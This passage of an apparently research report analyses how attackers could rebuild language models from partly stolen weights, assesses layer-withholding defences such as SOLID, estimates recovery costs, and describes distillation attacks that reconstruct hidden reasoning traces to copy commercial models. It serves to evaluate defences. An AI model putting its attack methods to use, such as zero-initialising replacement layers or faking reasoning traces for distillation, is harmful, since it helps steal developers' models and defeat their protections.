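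A version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, even after training on about 94 billion tokens and then on the original model's answers. Its developers reported much better results after several further stages of training, which Shrestha and colleagues did not reproduce.

Competition mathematics seems even more sensitive to layer removal. Wang and colleagues removed one or two layers from Qwen3-8B by three different methods and tested it on AIME 2024, whose 30 problems can require thousands of tokens of reasoning. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the average score was 45% with one layer missing and 15% with two. When they removed the two layers with the lowest Block Influence, every answer repeated a passage at least ten times, compared with one in ten answers from the original model. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the repetition,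 but the models still reasoned badly and scored well below the original.

The choice of layers made a large difference here too. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the model scored at most 20% on AIME without two of its middle layers, but up to 57% without the two layers just before the last. These figures are noisy. For the model missing the later layers, scores ranged from 20% to 57% across five learning rates, and choosing the best rate by its AIME score overstates the result.

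### Whether models use their deep layers well

The ease of removing deep layers may be a side effect of how developers train models. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 theory called the curse of depth, in which the variance of the running vector grows so quickly through the network that the deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged. It cites *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) among the work showing that redundancy increases with depth. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more specific explanation, which is that many attention heads in the deeper layers concentrate on the first token, whatever it is. Removing those heads hardly affects accuracy.

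Different training methods could make the deep layers more useful. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small language model that divides the normalised vector in layer n by √n, so that later layers contribute more. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* links better use of layers to several kinds of sparsity, in which many weights or connections are zero or inactive. Results from Llama 2 may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could skip the layers of a future model.

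Even with standard training, deep layers are poorly used rather than unused. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares models of different depths and reports that the standard design kept improving up to 256 layers, then got worse at 512. Gromov and colleagues found that prediction loss rose steadily as they removed layers, even after healing, so the deep layers were evidently contributing something that MMLU did not measure.

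### From removable layers to partial theft

An attacker who steals most of a model's layers can run it without the rest. If skipping the missing layers does little harm, the partial model is nearly as good as the full one. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who wants a model to sort documents or answer multiple-choice questions, but much weaker for one who wants a mathematics or coding assistant.

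The second step assumes that the attacker is missing layers that are easy to skip. Someone compressing a model chooses which layers to remove, but the layers an attacker is missing depend on the owner or on chance. The owner can withhold layers that are hard to skip (see the next section).

Studies that compare removal methods don't settle how much this matters. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3 8B and healed the model on training data from each test. Choosing layers by the paper's task-based score then worked about as well as choosing them by cosine similarity, though it worked better when half the layers were removed. Both methods were used to find layers the model could do without, whereas an owner would be looking for layers it needs.

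An attacker can fill the gap with new layers and train them, whereas someone compressing the model leaves the gap empty to keep the model small. Men and colleagues replaced the missing layers of Llama 2 7B with small trained networks, which raised the XSum score from 0.7 to 4.9, still far below the original model's 19.4. Full-sized replacements trained on more data might do much better. The removal results are therefore best read as a rough minimum for what a competent attacker could achieve with the same gap and healing budget.

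Healing needs data as well as computing. Public text is enough to repair general fluency, but the original model's answers appear to be much more useful. With eight layers missing from Llama 3.1 8B, healing on a public instruction dataset gave a recovery ratio of 32% on the written tests. Healing on the original model's answers to the same kind of prompts raised it to 63%. An attacker with the weights but no query access would not have those answers.

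The conclusion also leaves out the public models that an attacker could download for free. Shrestha and colleagues' tables imply that one of these, Gemma 2 2B, averages about 38% on the four written tests with about a third as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. The intact Llama averages about 51%. After healing, Llama averaged 43% with two low-scoring layers missing, 40% with three, 36% with six and 32% with eight. An attacker missing six layers would therefore have done better on these tests by downloading Gemma. On MMLU, though, Llama with eight layers missing scored 67%, ten points above Gemma. The comparison is only an illustration, since Llama 3.1 8B is public too, but it shows that a model with a recovery ratio of 70% can score lower than a smaller one that is free to download.

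### Four missing layers in Llama 3.1 8B

No one seems to have published tests that remove exactly four consecutive layers from the start, middle and end of Llama 3.1 8B. The closest experiments suggest that removing layers from these three places would have very different effects.

Skipping layers 1 to 4 would probably leave the model useless. Shrestha and colleagues generally left the first layer out of their single-layer removal charts because removing it gave such poor results, and Men and colleagues also found the earliest layers more critical than those that follow. Garcia replaced layers in GPT-2 Medium with copies of their neighbours. Overwriting one of the first two layers with the other changed the model's predictions at least 26 times as much as doing the same with almost any other neighbouring pair. An attacker would almost certainly have to train new layers.

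**Layers 15 to 18** are the least certain case. Men and colleagues removed four low-scoring layers from the compressed Llama 2 7B, which raised perplexity by 28% and lowered MMLU by 1.6 points without any healing. But when Wang and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary text, the four lowest-scoring were 25 to 28, counting from one, and none of the ten lowest was among layers 15 to 18. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing single layers near the middle of Llama damaged its arithmetic. Removing layers 15 to 18 would therefore probably do more damage than removing layers 25 to 28, for which the results for three and six missing layers suggest a recovery ratio of about 70% on maths and code after healing.

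Layers 29 to 32 are hard to do without because they include the last layer. When Men and colleagues removed only that layer from Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.6 to 13.4, more than it rose when four low-scoring layers were removed in the compressed copy. Removing only the last layer's feed-forward block had nearly the same effect, while removing only its attention block made almost no difference. They suggest that this feed-forward block works as part of the final step that turns vectors into token scores. Healing would repair some of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues' results for three and six end layers suggest a recovery ratio of 60–70% on maths and code, with a high risk of failure on summaries.

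Each of the three gaps contains 10.9% of the model's parameters, so the withheld fraction alone is a poor guide to how much an attacker loses by skipping those layers.

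## Which layers are hardest to replace

Skipping the first layers of a language model does far more damage than skipping most later ones. If the first layers are also the hardest to retrain, a vendor could publish nearly all of a model and still prevent copying. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker missing only the first one or two layers recovered essentially nothing, but their attacker always started the missing layers from random weights. Hiding the first layers of image classifiers did little to stop an attacker who started from a public model instead.

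### Attacking a partly open model

Huang and colleagues propose semi-open models for customers such as healthcare organisations, which may not be allowed to send their data to an outside service. These customers run and adapt the model on their own machines, with a few closed layers inside secure hardware.

Customers can fine-tune the model about equally well whether its first or last layers are closed. After fine-tuning for mathematics, Llama 2 70B scored 62.4% on GSM8K with its first two layers closed and 62.5% with its last two closed. The number of closed layers matters more. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2 7B's score from 20% to 29% with one layer closed, but only to 22% with five closed.

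The attacker is a customer who can see both the model's answers and the vectors that leave the closed layers. In the main experiment, the attacker collects responses to about 51,000 prompts, half from training questions for MMLU and half from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The attacker then fills the gap with random weights and trains in one of three ways:

- train every layer on the victim's answers
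- train only the replacement layers on the answers and freeze the published ones
- train the replacement layers to reproduce the recorded vectors

The victim models were Llama 2 70B and 7B (both chat versions), Mistral 7B, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion). Sixteen benchmarks covered common sense, reading, factual knowledge, code, mathematics and general ability.

The defence withholds layers from the input end. *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) called it EX-Priv. It later became SCARA, and then SOLID in the October 2025 version of the study, which has the newest results.

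### First layers against last layers

The table shows average recovery ratios when the attacker trained every layer.

| Victim | First layers withheld | Last layer withheld | Everything withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 21.9% (two layers) | 77.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.3% (one layer) | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% (one layer) | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 23.9% (two layers) | 88.9% | 22.4% |

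By this measure, withholding two of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers, or 2.5% of its parameters, protected it as well as withholding all of them. A ratio of 22% means that the attacker recovered nothing, because guessing earns about that much on the multiple-choice tests. A direct comparison of the first two and last two layers makes this clearer:

| Test | Victim | First two withheld | Last two withheld | Everything withheld |
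|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (two options) | 80.7% | 50.5% | 79.1% | 50.8% |
| MMLU (four options) | 63.1% | 23.2% | 63.6% | 23.0% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 73.5% | 0.0% | 52.7% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.0% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 0.0% |

The surrogate missing the first two layers is useless by any standard, not only when compared with the baseline with everything withheld. That baseline is very weak, since it comes from training 70 billion random parameters on 51,000 examples, so matching it would normally be little evidence that a defence works.

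Withholding the last two layers offered some protection. The surrogate scored only about half as high as the victim on mathematics and programming, though it matched the victim on MMLU, helped by an attack set that was half MMLU questions. These results come from a single training run of the 70B model, with one random seed.

Collecting 500,000 examples instead of 51,000 raised the attacker's recovery ratio on Llama 2 7B from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last layer was missing, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% when the first layer was missing. On Llama 2 70B, all three training methods gave almost the same results.

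### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about an infinitely deep transformer. The attacker has an exact copy of every layer except one, which lies a fraction α of the way through. If α is below a threshold α*, the surrogate almost certainly ends up giving every token the same vector, which makes its output useless. If α is above α*, there is at least one victim model whose surrogate avoids this on some input, however bad the replacement layer is.

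Each layer in the theorem has attention and a residual connection but no feed-forward block:

φ(X) = X + AX

Each row of X is one token's vector. A contains the attention weights, and each of its rows sums to 1, so the layer adds to each token a weighted average of all the tokens. Suppose two tokens have the values 11 and 9, and each gives a weight of 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other. The layer turns them into 21.5 and 18.5. Their mean doubles from 10 to 20, but each token's distance from the mean grows only from 1 to 1.5. After 32 such layers, that distance would be about a hundred-thousandth of the mean.

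This doesn't happen to tokens with no shared part. The values 1 and −1 become 1.5 and −1.5, then 2.25 and −2.25, and stay distinct. But a bad replacement layer can introduce a shared part. If it makes both tokens attend only to the first token, 1 and −1 become 2 and 0, which have a shared part of 1. Each later layer doubles that shared part, and after enough layers it is much larger than the differences.

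If differences grow by a factor of at most 1 + β per layer, comparing the two growth rates gives

α* = log₂(2 ÷ (1 + β))

With β = 0.5, as in the example, the threshold is 41% of the way through the network. Huang and colleagues do not measure β in a real model, so the formula does not predict where the threshold should be in one.

A more serious problem than the theorem's simplifications is that it cannot explain why the copy fails and the original works. It assumes that the replacement's weights come from a continuous random distribution, which the researchers justify by the randomness of training by gradient descent. But the victim's own layers also came from random training, so the theorem, taken literally, implies that the victim's output collapses too. The proof also treats the shared part as exactly doubling in every layer, whatever the layer's weights. If that were true, a replacement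 could not introduce a shared part where there was none before.

Infinite depth also matters, because it lets even the smallest error grow until it causes collapse. In each layer of the example, the shared part grows by a third relative to the differences, which compounds to a factor of about 7,500 over 31 layers. If a good replacement introduced a shared part one millionth the size of the differences, the shared part would still be less than 1% of their size after those 31 layers. Real models also have feed-forward blocks and other weights that can counteract the collapse.

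The simpler argument given earlier for layer removal, that an error in an early layer causes more damage than one in a late layer, does apply to real models. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem for how much this matters.

### Where the transition falls in real models

Huang and colleagues withheld single layers at different depths of Llama 2 7B and repeated the attack. The table counts layers from one and assumes the experiment covered every second layer, as described, although the published column labels for the first half seem inconsistent with this. "Starting loss" is the surrogate's prediction loss before any training. Picking tokens uniformly at random would give a loss of 10.4. The recovery ratio is the average score divided by the victim's average score, so guessing would score about 31%.

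| Withheld layer | Starting loss | MMLU | GSM8K | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (victim) | – | 45.8% | 20.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 11.1 | 24.3% | 0.0% | 31% |
| 9 | 10.8 | 24.8% | 0.0% | 30% |
| 15 | 11.1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 32% |
| 17 | 10.4 | 43.2% | 0.0% | 37% |
| 21 | 8.9 | 49.4% | 0.0% | 51% |
| 25 | 6.1 | 49.7% | 0.8% | 69% |
| 31 | 3.1 | 50.6% | 15.8% | 86% |
| All 32 | 11.2 | 24.5% | 0.0% | 31% |

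MMLU scores recover sharply between layers 15 and 17, but mathematics scores recover much later and more gradually. With layer 25 withheld, the surrogate beat the victim on MMLU but solved almost no mathematics problems. So errors after layer 17 matter little for multiple-choice questions but can still ruin longer answers.

The transition also occurs at different layers in different models. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, like Llama 2 7B, but its transition comes at about layer 24. Phi-2 also has 32 layers. Withholding its first two kept the attacker's performance close to guessing, while withholding the next two let the attacker recover 56%.

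The results for the middle layers conflict with research on removing layers. *FoldGPT* found that most single middle layers barely change the direction of the vector passing through them, so a Llama 2 7B that skipped layer 9 or layer 15 would probably still answer many questions correctly. But the attacker here did no better than guessing, even after training a replacement layer on 51,000 examples. Starting from a random layer is evidently much worse than leaving the layer out.

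An attacker can easily avoid this problem by initializing to zero the matrices that produce the output of the new layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. The layer then passes its input on unchanged, so training begins from the model with that layer skipped. This would probably eliminate much of the apparent protection from withholding a middle layer. It would help less with the first layer, because removing that layer severely damages a language model. The evidence therefore still supports the finding that the first layer or two are hard to replace, but not the claim that every layer before the fourteenth is equally hard.

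### Choosing the number of layers without running the attack

SOLID uses the starting loss to decide how many layers to withhold. The researchers call it distillation difficulty:

DD(I) = E[loss of the model with random weights in the withheld layers I]

The score is an estimate based on 1,500 text samples and three sets of random weights. The vendor withholds the first layer, then the first two, and so on. It stops at the first set whose score is at least 95% of the score with everything withheld. For Llama 2 7B, the score with everything withheld is 11.19, so the target is 10.63. Withholding the first layer alone gives 11.1, so the vendor stops there.

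The published scores do not always fit this rule. For Phi-2 the target would be 10.75, but withholding the two layers that SOLID chose gives 10.07, and even withholding the first 16 layers gives 9.82. With a target of 88% instead of 95%, the rule would have selected the two layers.

The score still predicts the results of this attack well, with a correlation between −0.92 and −0.98 with the average recovery ratio for the four models from Phi-1.5 to Llama 2 7B. The theoretical reason for using it is weaker. Huang and colleagues argue that training changes the weights of a large network so little that the loss before training approximates the loss afterwards. But when layers 3 and 4 of Phi-2 are withheld, the surrogate starts with a loss of 7.07, far too high for a usable model, and training raises its performance to 56% of the victim's.

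The score fails on OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, where the correlation is −0.33. The attacker replaced that model's first two layers, starting from random weights, and closed 71% of the gap between guessing and the victim. The hardest pair to replace was in the middle, where the attacker still closed 52%. Huang and colleagues say that the score is less effective for smaller models, and they had already raised doubts about using it on shallow ones. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, because Phi-1.5 has 24 layers, like OPT-350M, and follows the usual pattern.

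The score measures how poorly the model performs when an attacker fills in the missing layers with random weights. It rates layers 1 and 15 of Llama 2 7B as equally hard to replace, although an attacker can probably skip layer 15 but not layer 1. A vendor would get a more useful score by testing several options, including skipping the missing layers and substituting publicly available ones, and using the lowest loss as the score.

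### Why image classifiers gave the opposite result

Zhang and colleagues closed 90% of the gap on average when they attacked Serdab, which hides a classifier's first four layers. Huang and colleagues' attack on the first layers of language models failed, for at least four possible reasons.

**Access to a public base model** is the best-supported explanation. Zhang and colleagues filled the gap with the first layers of a public classifier, which were already close to the victim's. Meta made the chat version of Llama 2 70B from an openly available base model, but Huang and colleagues did not let their attacker use that base model. Stitching experiments suggest that trained layers would have helped a great deal. When Kotama and colleagues replaced Pythia's first five layers with layers from RWKV, an unrelated model, its ARC-Easy score fell by less than six points. Huang and colleagues' attacker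 was missing only the first layer of Llama 2 7B, but scored 27.0% on the same test, where guessing gets about 25%. The victim scored 74.4%.

The same difference also involves random initialisation, but one earlier result suggests that this does not always defeat the attack. In the *TransLinkGuard* tests, where the attacker apparently also started from random weights, LLaMA2-7B's first layer was easier to replace than its last layer and output matrix on three of the four tasks, the reverse of Huang and colleagues' ordering. However, each victim model had been fine-tuned for a single task and the attacker trained on correct answers to that task, which may be easier than recovering a general model. If the attacker actually used Meta's public weights, the result would instead support the first explanation.

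The number of queries cannot explain the conflict, because Zhang and colleagues' attacker had at most 500 for the CIFAR datasets, about a hundredth as many as Huang and colleagues' attacker. The size of the missing layers might explain it. In the standard layouts, the first four layers of ResNet18 have roughly 100,000 parameters, while the first layer of Llama 2 7B has about 200 million. Two layers of OPT-350M have about 25 million, and its first layers were replaceable. But size cannot explain why early layers are harder to replace than late ones within one language model, because all its layers have the same number of parameters.

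The training may also have been inadequate. On 51,000 examples, the attack that trained every layer of Llama 2 7B ran for about 2,000 steps at a learning rate typical of fine-tuning, which is low for layers that start from random numbers. The largest dataset allowed about ten times as many steps at the same rate.

The attack on the recorded vectors is harder to dismiss. It used a higher learning rate and, on the full set of prompts, would have run for about 48,000 steps. The prompts also contain millions of tokens, and by the rough count used earlier for boundary activations, about 49,000 could in principle determine a layer of Llama 2 7B. The attack still recovered nothing when the first layers were missing, although it worked almost as well as the others when the last layer was missing. Huang and colleagues do not seem to report how closely the replacements matched the recorded vectors,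 so it is unclear whether they fitted badly or fitted well but left small errors that later layers amplified. If the errors were small, a short period of training on the victim's answers might repair the model, as it did when Sakamoto and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-0.6B. Huang and colleagues did not test the methods in combination.

Architecture may also affect which layers are hardest to replace. A classifier's early features work for almost any image, while the first layers of a language model have to work with that model's own token vectors. But the two studies also differ in starting weights, gap size and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

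A fairly simple experiment would separate the first two explanations from the rest. An experimenter would withhold the first two layers of the chat version of Llama 2 70B, fill the gap once with random weights and once with the base model's layers, and run the same attack on both. If the attack succeeded with the base model's layers, as seems likely, withholding early layers would protect only vendors whose pre-trained weights are not closely related to any public model's. Running the same pair of attacks on a classifier would then show how much of the remaining difference is due to architecture.

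## How recovery cost grows with the share withheld

An owner deciding how many layers to withhold would want to know how the computation needed to rebuild the model grows with the fraction withheld. Nobody seems to have published this relationship for a language model. Simple arithmetic gives the computation per training token, which depends surprisingly little on how many layers are missing. The number of training tokens needed matters far more, and the evidence on it comes mostly from experiments unrelated to model theft.

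### What the curve measures

Let w be the withheld fraction and q the quality the attacker wants. The curve is

C(w, q) = lowest cost of any attack that reaches quality q with a fraction w missing

Sakamoto and colleagues define the attacker's cost for locked models in much the same way, and they also include trial and error. If an attacker has to try five learning rates to find one that works, all five runs count.

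The excludability ratio is C divided by the cost of training the original model. It is zero when nothing is withheld, because the attacker already has the model. When everything is withheld, the attacker must distil the original or train an equivalent model, whichever costs less.

Getting more layers can never raise the recovery cost, because the attacker can ignore the extra ones. But two attackers who are missing different layers can face very different costs at the same withheld fraction. Huang and colleagues' attacker, for example, recovered most of Llama 2 7B's performance without its last layer and almost none without its first. Each withheld fraction therefore has a range of costs, from the easiest set of missing layers to the hardest.

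### A measurement on small image classifiers

The closest thing to a direct measurement is in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), where an attacker tries to infer a network's weights from a chip's power use. For each weight, the attacker guesses possible values, predicts how power use would vary across inputs under each guess, and keeps the one that best fits the recorded measurements, called traces. The attack works from the first layer to the last, so if it fails partway, the attacker has only the early layers.

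Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered, gave the others random weights, and trained the network on labelled CIFAR-10 images. They recorded how many images the network needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the victim's accuracy. Having more of the victim's layers substantially reduced that number in all three networks they tested, which had 8, 11 and 21 layers.

Counting layers overstates the attacker's share of the 8-layer network. Going by the published dimensions, the first four layers contain only 12% of the weights, so an attacker who has those layers is still missing the other 88%.

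The comparison also overstates the value of the held layers, because the attacker without them trained from scratch instead of starting from a public image classifier, which would have supplied similar early layers. Both attackers had correctly labelled images from a standard training set, which someone stealing a private model might not have.

The same study shows that extracting layers can cost more than training replacements. In the 11-layer network, the attack needed about 500 traces to approximately recover the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. For the 21-layer network, 200,000 traces were not enough to recover every layer, and processing them took about 2,400 GPU-hours, worth over $5,000. An attacker may therefore spend the least by stopping the extraction early and training the remaining layers.

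These figures come from simulated traces without noise. With a realistic amount of noise, 12 million traces recovered only 34% of the weights in the first layer of another network.

### The cost of one token

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which takes two operations per weight to carry the error signal back through a layer and another two to work out how the layer's weights should change. A frozen layer doesn't require the last two, and it requires the first two only if there are trainable layers before it.

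In Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 layers and the output matrix contain 7.50 billion weights. Training everything takes 6 operations per weight for each token, or 45 billion operations per token. The input table adds almost no computation because the model only looks up entries in it.

Now suppose the attacker is missing layers 15 to 18, freezes all the others, and trains the replacements through the model's output. For each token, the attacker has to:

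- run the whole model: 2 × 7.50 = 15.0 billion operations
- carry the error signal from the output back to layer 15: 2 × 4.45 = 8.9 billion
- calculate the changes to the four new layers: 2 × 0.87 = 1.7 billion

The total is about 26 billion operations per token, or 57% of what training the whole model takes. An attacker who has recorded the activations at both boundaries can train the four layers separately, which takes 6 × 0.87 billion, or about 5 billion, operations per token. If the attacker has to run the victim model to make those recordings, that adds 15 billion operations per token.

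The table gives the same calculation, in billions of operations per token, for other gaps in the middle of the model. It excludes the comparisons between tokens in the attention blocks, which add more work for long texts.

| Missing layers | Withheld fraction | Training through the output | Training on boundary activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7% | 24 | 1.3 |
| 15–18 | 10.9% | 26 | 5.2 |
| 13–20 | 21.7% | 28 | 10.5 |
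| 9–24 | 43.5% | 34 | 20.9 |
| All, with both tables | 100% | 45 | – |

Without boundary activations, an attacker missing even a single layer needs more than half as much compute per token as one who trains the whole model. The position of the missing layers matters about as much as their number. Replacing four layers takes 32 billion operations per token at the start of the model and 20 billion at the end.

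An attacker who makes several passes over the same text can save a little more computation by storing the activations that enter the missing layers. With layers 15 to 18 missing, this avoids 6 billion operations per token on each repeat but takes 8 kilobytes of storage per token, or about 8 terabytes for a billion tokens.

An attacker who needed as many tokens as the original training run would have an excludability ratio of 0.57. To reach 0.1, the attacker would have to recover the model with only 18% of those tokens. Large savings must therefore come from using fewer tokens or from having the boundary activations.

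### How many tokens the repair takes

Most of the evidence on token counts comes from pruning, in which developers remove part of a model and retrain the rest. Early examples include Sheared LLaMA and Nvidia's Minitron models. A more recent one, *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), combines pruning with distillation to make a smaller Polish-language model.

*Small LLMs* (2026) compares pruning with training from scratch. One of its tests halved the parameter count of Llama 3.1 8B by narrowing every layer. The table lists these results alongside the removal experiments described earlier. For comparison, Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

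| Model and study | Removed | Retraining | Quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 models (Gromov and colleagues) | Up to about 45% of layers | 164 or 328 million tokens | MMLU score almost unchanged |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Shrestha and colleagues) | 8 of 32 layers (22% of parameters) | About 90,000 of the original model's answers | Recovery ratio of 90% on multiple choice, 63% on written answers |
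| Llama 3.1 8B, Minitron version (Shrestha and colleagues) | 16 of 32 layers (43% of parameters) | About 94 billion tokens | Recovery ratio of 49% on school mathematics, 34% on programming |
| Llama 3.1 8B (*Small LLMs*) | Half the parameters, from every layer | 10 billion tokens | Average of 66.3% on eight tests, against 46.8% from scratch |
| Same | Same | 30 billion tokens | Average of 68.6%, against 55.5% from scratch |

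Even the largest of these budgets is about 0.6% of the tokens Meta used. Only the MMLU result comes close to full recovery, and MMLU is the kind of test on which removing layers lowers scores least. If a surrogate trained on so few tokens were as good as the victim, withholding part of a model would give almost no protection.

The rows do not form a single curve because the models had different parts removed and were evaluated on different tests. Shrestha and colleagues warn that the Minitron model is not directly comparable to their own, since its developers also used different data and a different training process. The table gives the Minitron model's scores before its later training in mathematics and code, instruction following and human preferences. An attacker who wanted those skills might have to pay for similar training.

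### How much of a head start the weights give

The results in *Small LLMs* make it possible to estimate how many tokens the inherited weights save. After 10 billion tokens, the pruned model had a prediction loss of 2.55. The model trained from scratch had a loss of 3.11 after 10 billion tokens and 2.80 after 30 billion, so tripling the tokens lowered its loss by 0.31. If each further tripling did the same, it would need

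30 billion × 3^((2.80 − 2.55) ÷ 0.31) ≈ 73 billion tokens

to match the pruned model. The inherited weights would then have cut the number of tokens by a factor of seven.

Retraining on 30 billion tokens lowered the pruned model's loss to 2.47. By the same extrapolation, training from scratch would take about 97 billion tokens to match it, only three times as many. When models are compared by average test scores instead of loss, the factors are about twelve and five.

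These are extrapolations from two points, and progress normally slows as training continues, so the true savings are probably larger. Still, by both measures, the relative saving seems to shrink as the attacker demands a better model. Measured by loss, the saving is 63 billion tokens in one case and 67 billion in the other, so the weights seem to save a roughly fixed amount of training rather than a fixed proportion of it. Layers that do not fit together save less. With such layers, Long and colleagues' attacker still needed roughly 60% of the computation of training from scratch.

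### Why a thief would find it harder

Researchers who prune a model have the complete original, which a thief lacks. Someone pruning Llama 3.1 8B can run the original on any text, record activations anywhere in the network, and train the smaller model to match all 128,256 output scores at every token. A thief with ordinary access may see only the token the victim model outputs, and the provider may charge for queries or limit their number.

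Buying training text from the victim can cost more than the training itself. Suppose an attacker trains layers 15 to 18 on 10 billion tokens written by the victim. This takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, which would cost about $360 on a GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Even at ten cents per million tokens, the text would cost $1,000. The excludability ratio omits this expense because it counts only computation.

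Public data is free, but it was a poor substitute for the victim's own answers when Shrestha and colleagues healed a shortened Llama.

Developers who prune a model also choose what to remove, which a thief cannot do. But pruning is harder in one respect, because the finished model must work with fewer parameters, while a thief can put back layers of the original size. The token counts for pruned models are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for an attack.

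The narrowed Llama is a particularly loose comparison because every layer lost some of its parameters, whereas a thief usually has most layers complete and lacks the others entirely. Sakamoto and colleagues came closer to that situation when they rebuilt 44% of a small model's parameters, using about a fifth of the computation of an efficient pre-training run.

### Layers lost during training

Another estimate comes from models that lose layers by accident. When many rented machines train a model together, all the machines holding one stage may go offline at once, and the only copy of that stage's weights is lost. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) replaces the missing stage with a weighted average of the stages on either side, giving more weight to the one that was changing faster, and then continues training.

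One experiment compared ways of replacing a missing stage, or block of consecutive layers, in a language model with 500 million parameters. Copying the previous stage worked much better than starting from random weights, and averaging the two neighbouring stages worked better still. A thief missing layers 15 to 18 of Llama could do the same by averaging layers 11 to 14 with layers 19 to 22.

Their timings also allow a rough estimate of how much extra training each lost stage requires. The model has 24 layers in six stages. The published training times imply that it took 10,000 steps to reach a training loss of 2.85 without interruptions. With a 5% chance of losing a stage in any hour, it took 14,500 steps over 368 hours. That implies about 18 failures, each adding about 250 steps, or 2.5% of the uninterrupted run. At the highest failure rate, 16% an hour, the same calculation gives about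 1.3% per failure. If the rates apply to each stage separately, there were more failures and each added fewer steps.

So replacing about a sixth of the layers took, on average, at most a few percent of the original training. A thief would probably need more. Some stages were lost early in training, before they had learned much, while a thief has to replace layers from a finished model. Blagoev and colleagues also continued with the original training data and updated every layer. Even then, recovery was sometimes incomplete. After 30,000 steps at the highest failure rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity of 17.6 on web text, compared with 16.1 for one that had lost no layers.

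The method cannot restore the first or last stage, because each has only one neighbour, and copying that neighbour causes a large drop in performance. A second version addresses this by regularly swapping the first stage with the second, and the last with the second-to-last, during training, so that each learns part of its neighbour's function. An owner worried about theft would have no reason to train a model that way.

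### The black-box end

An attacker with none of the weights can train an equivalent model from scratch or distil one from the victim's outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues say the two methods have costs of the same order of magnitude, citing *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

Distillation does not take far less computation than training without a teacher, partly because it takes more computation per token. If the student is the size of Llama 3.1 8B and the attacker also has to run a teacher of that size, each token takes 60 billion operations: 45 billion to train the student and 15 billion to run the teacher. Distillation then saves computation only if it reduces the number of tokens by more than a quarter. An attacker using an API pays the provider to run the teacher.

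This comparison assumes the student starts from random weights. Real attackers are more likely to start with a public model that already writes well and use the victim to teach it particular skills, such as mathematical reasoning. That can cost far less than pre-training, so the black-box end of the curve may be much lower in practice.

Providers try to make recovery harder by protecting reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have tested these defences too early, by measuring the student model immediately after distillation. A serious attacker would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its correct attempts more likely.

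The first defence tested was antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's outputs to make them poor training material. The student was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. At settings that reduced the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%, the defence left the student weaker after distillation, but after reinforcement learning the student did almost as well as one trained on unaltered outputs. Only a setting that reduced the teacher's performance by 86% did lasting damage to the student, and that would make the teacher commercially useless.

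Many commercial services hide the full reasoning trace and return only a summary. To get around this, Javaheri and colleagues gave the summary and final answer to a small public model and asked it to write plausible reasoning steps. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on those steps. In a test with an open teacher model, the student was weaker after distillation than one trained on the real traces. After reinforcement learning, the difference essentially disappeared on the two harder mathematics tests.

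The attack gave similar results against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose full traces the researchers had obtained by another method. They also attacked Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full traces for comparison.

Distillation made the student more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it succeed more reliably. The distilled examples only have to show the student roughly how to approach a problem, which may be why reconstructed working was good enough.

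All these experiments used mathematics, and no student that received both kinds of training had more than 3 billion parameters, so the results do not show how hard it would be to copy a frontier model. They do suggest that hiding reasoning traces hinders black-box copying less than tests immediately after distillation imply. If an outsider can copy a skill easily, the victim's layers are worth less to anyone who wants only that skill.

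Having some of the layers might still reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Javaheri and colleagues expect the most useful defences to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, although attackers reportedly spread their requests over multiple accounts and locations. If such detection became effective, it might catch an outsider who needed millions of answers, while an attacker with most of the model might need few enough to escape notice.

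### What could differ for frontier models

The token counts above come from models with at most 70 billion parameters, so applying them to frontier models is extrapolation. If the original training run cost $100 million and the attacker pays 57% as much per token, as in the running example, the attack costs about $570,000 in computation when it requires 1% of the original tokens and $11.4 million when it requires 20%. No experiment has established which figure is closer to the cost of building a surrogate as good as the victim.

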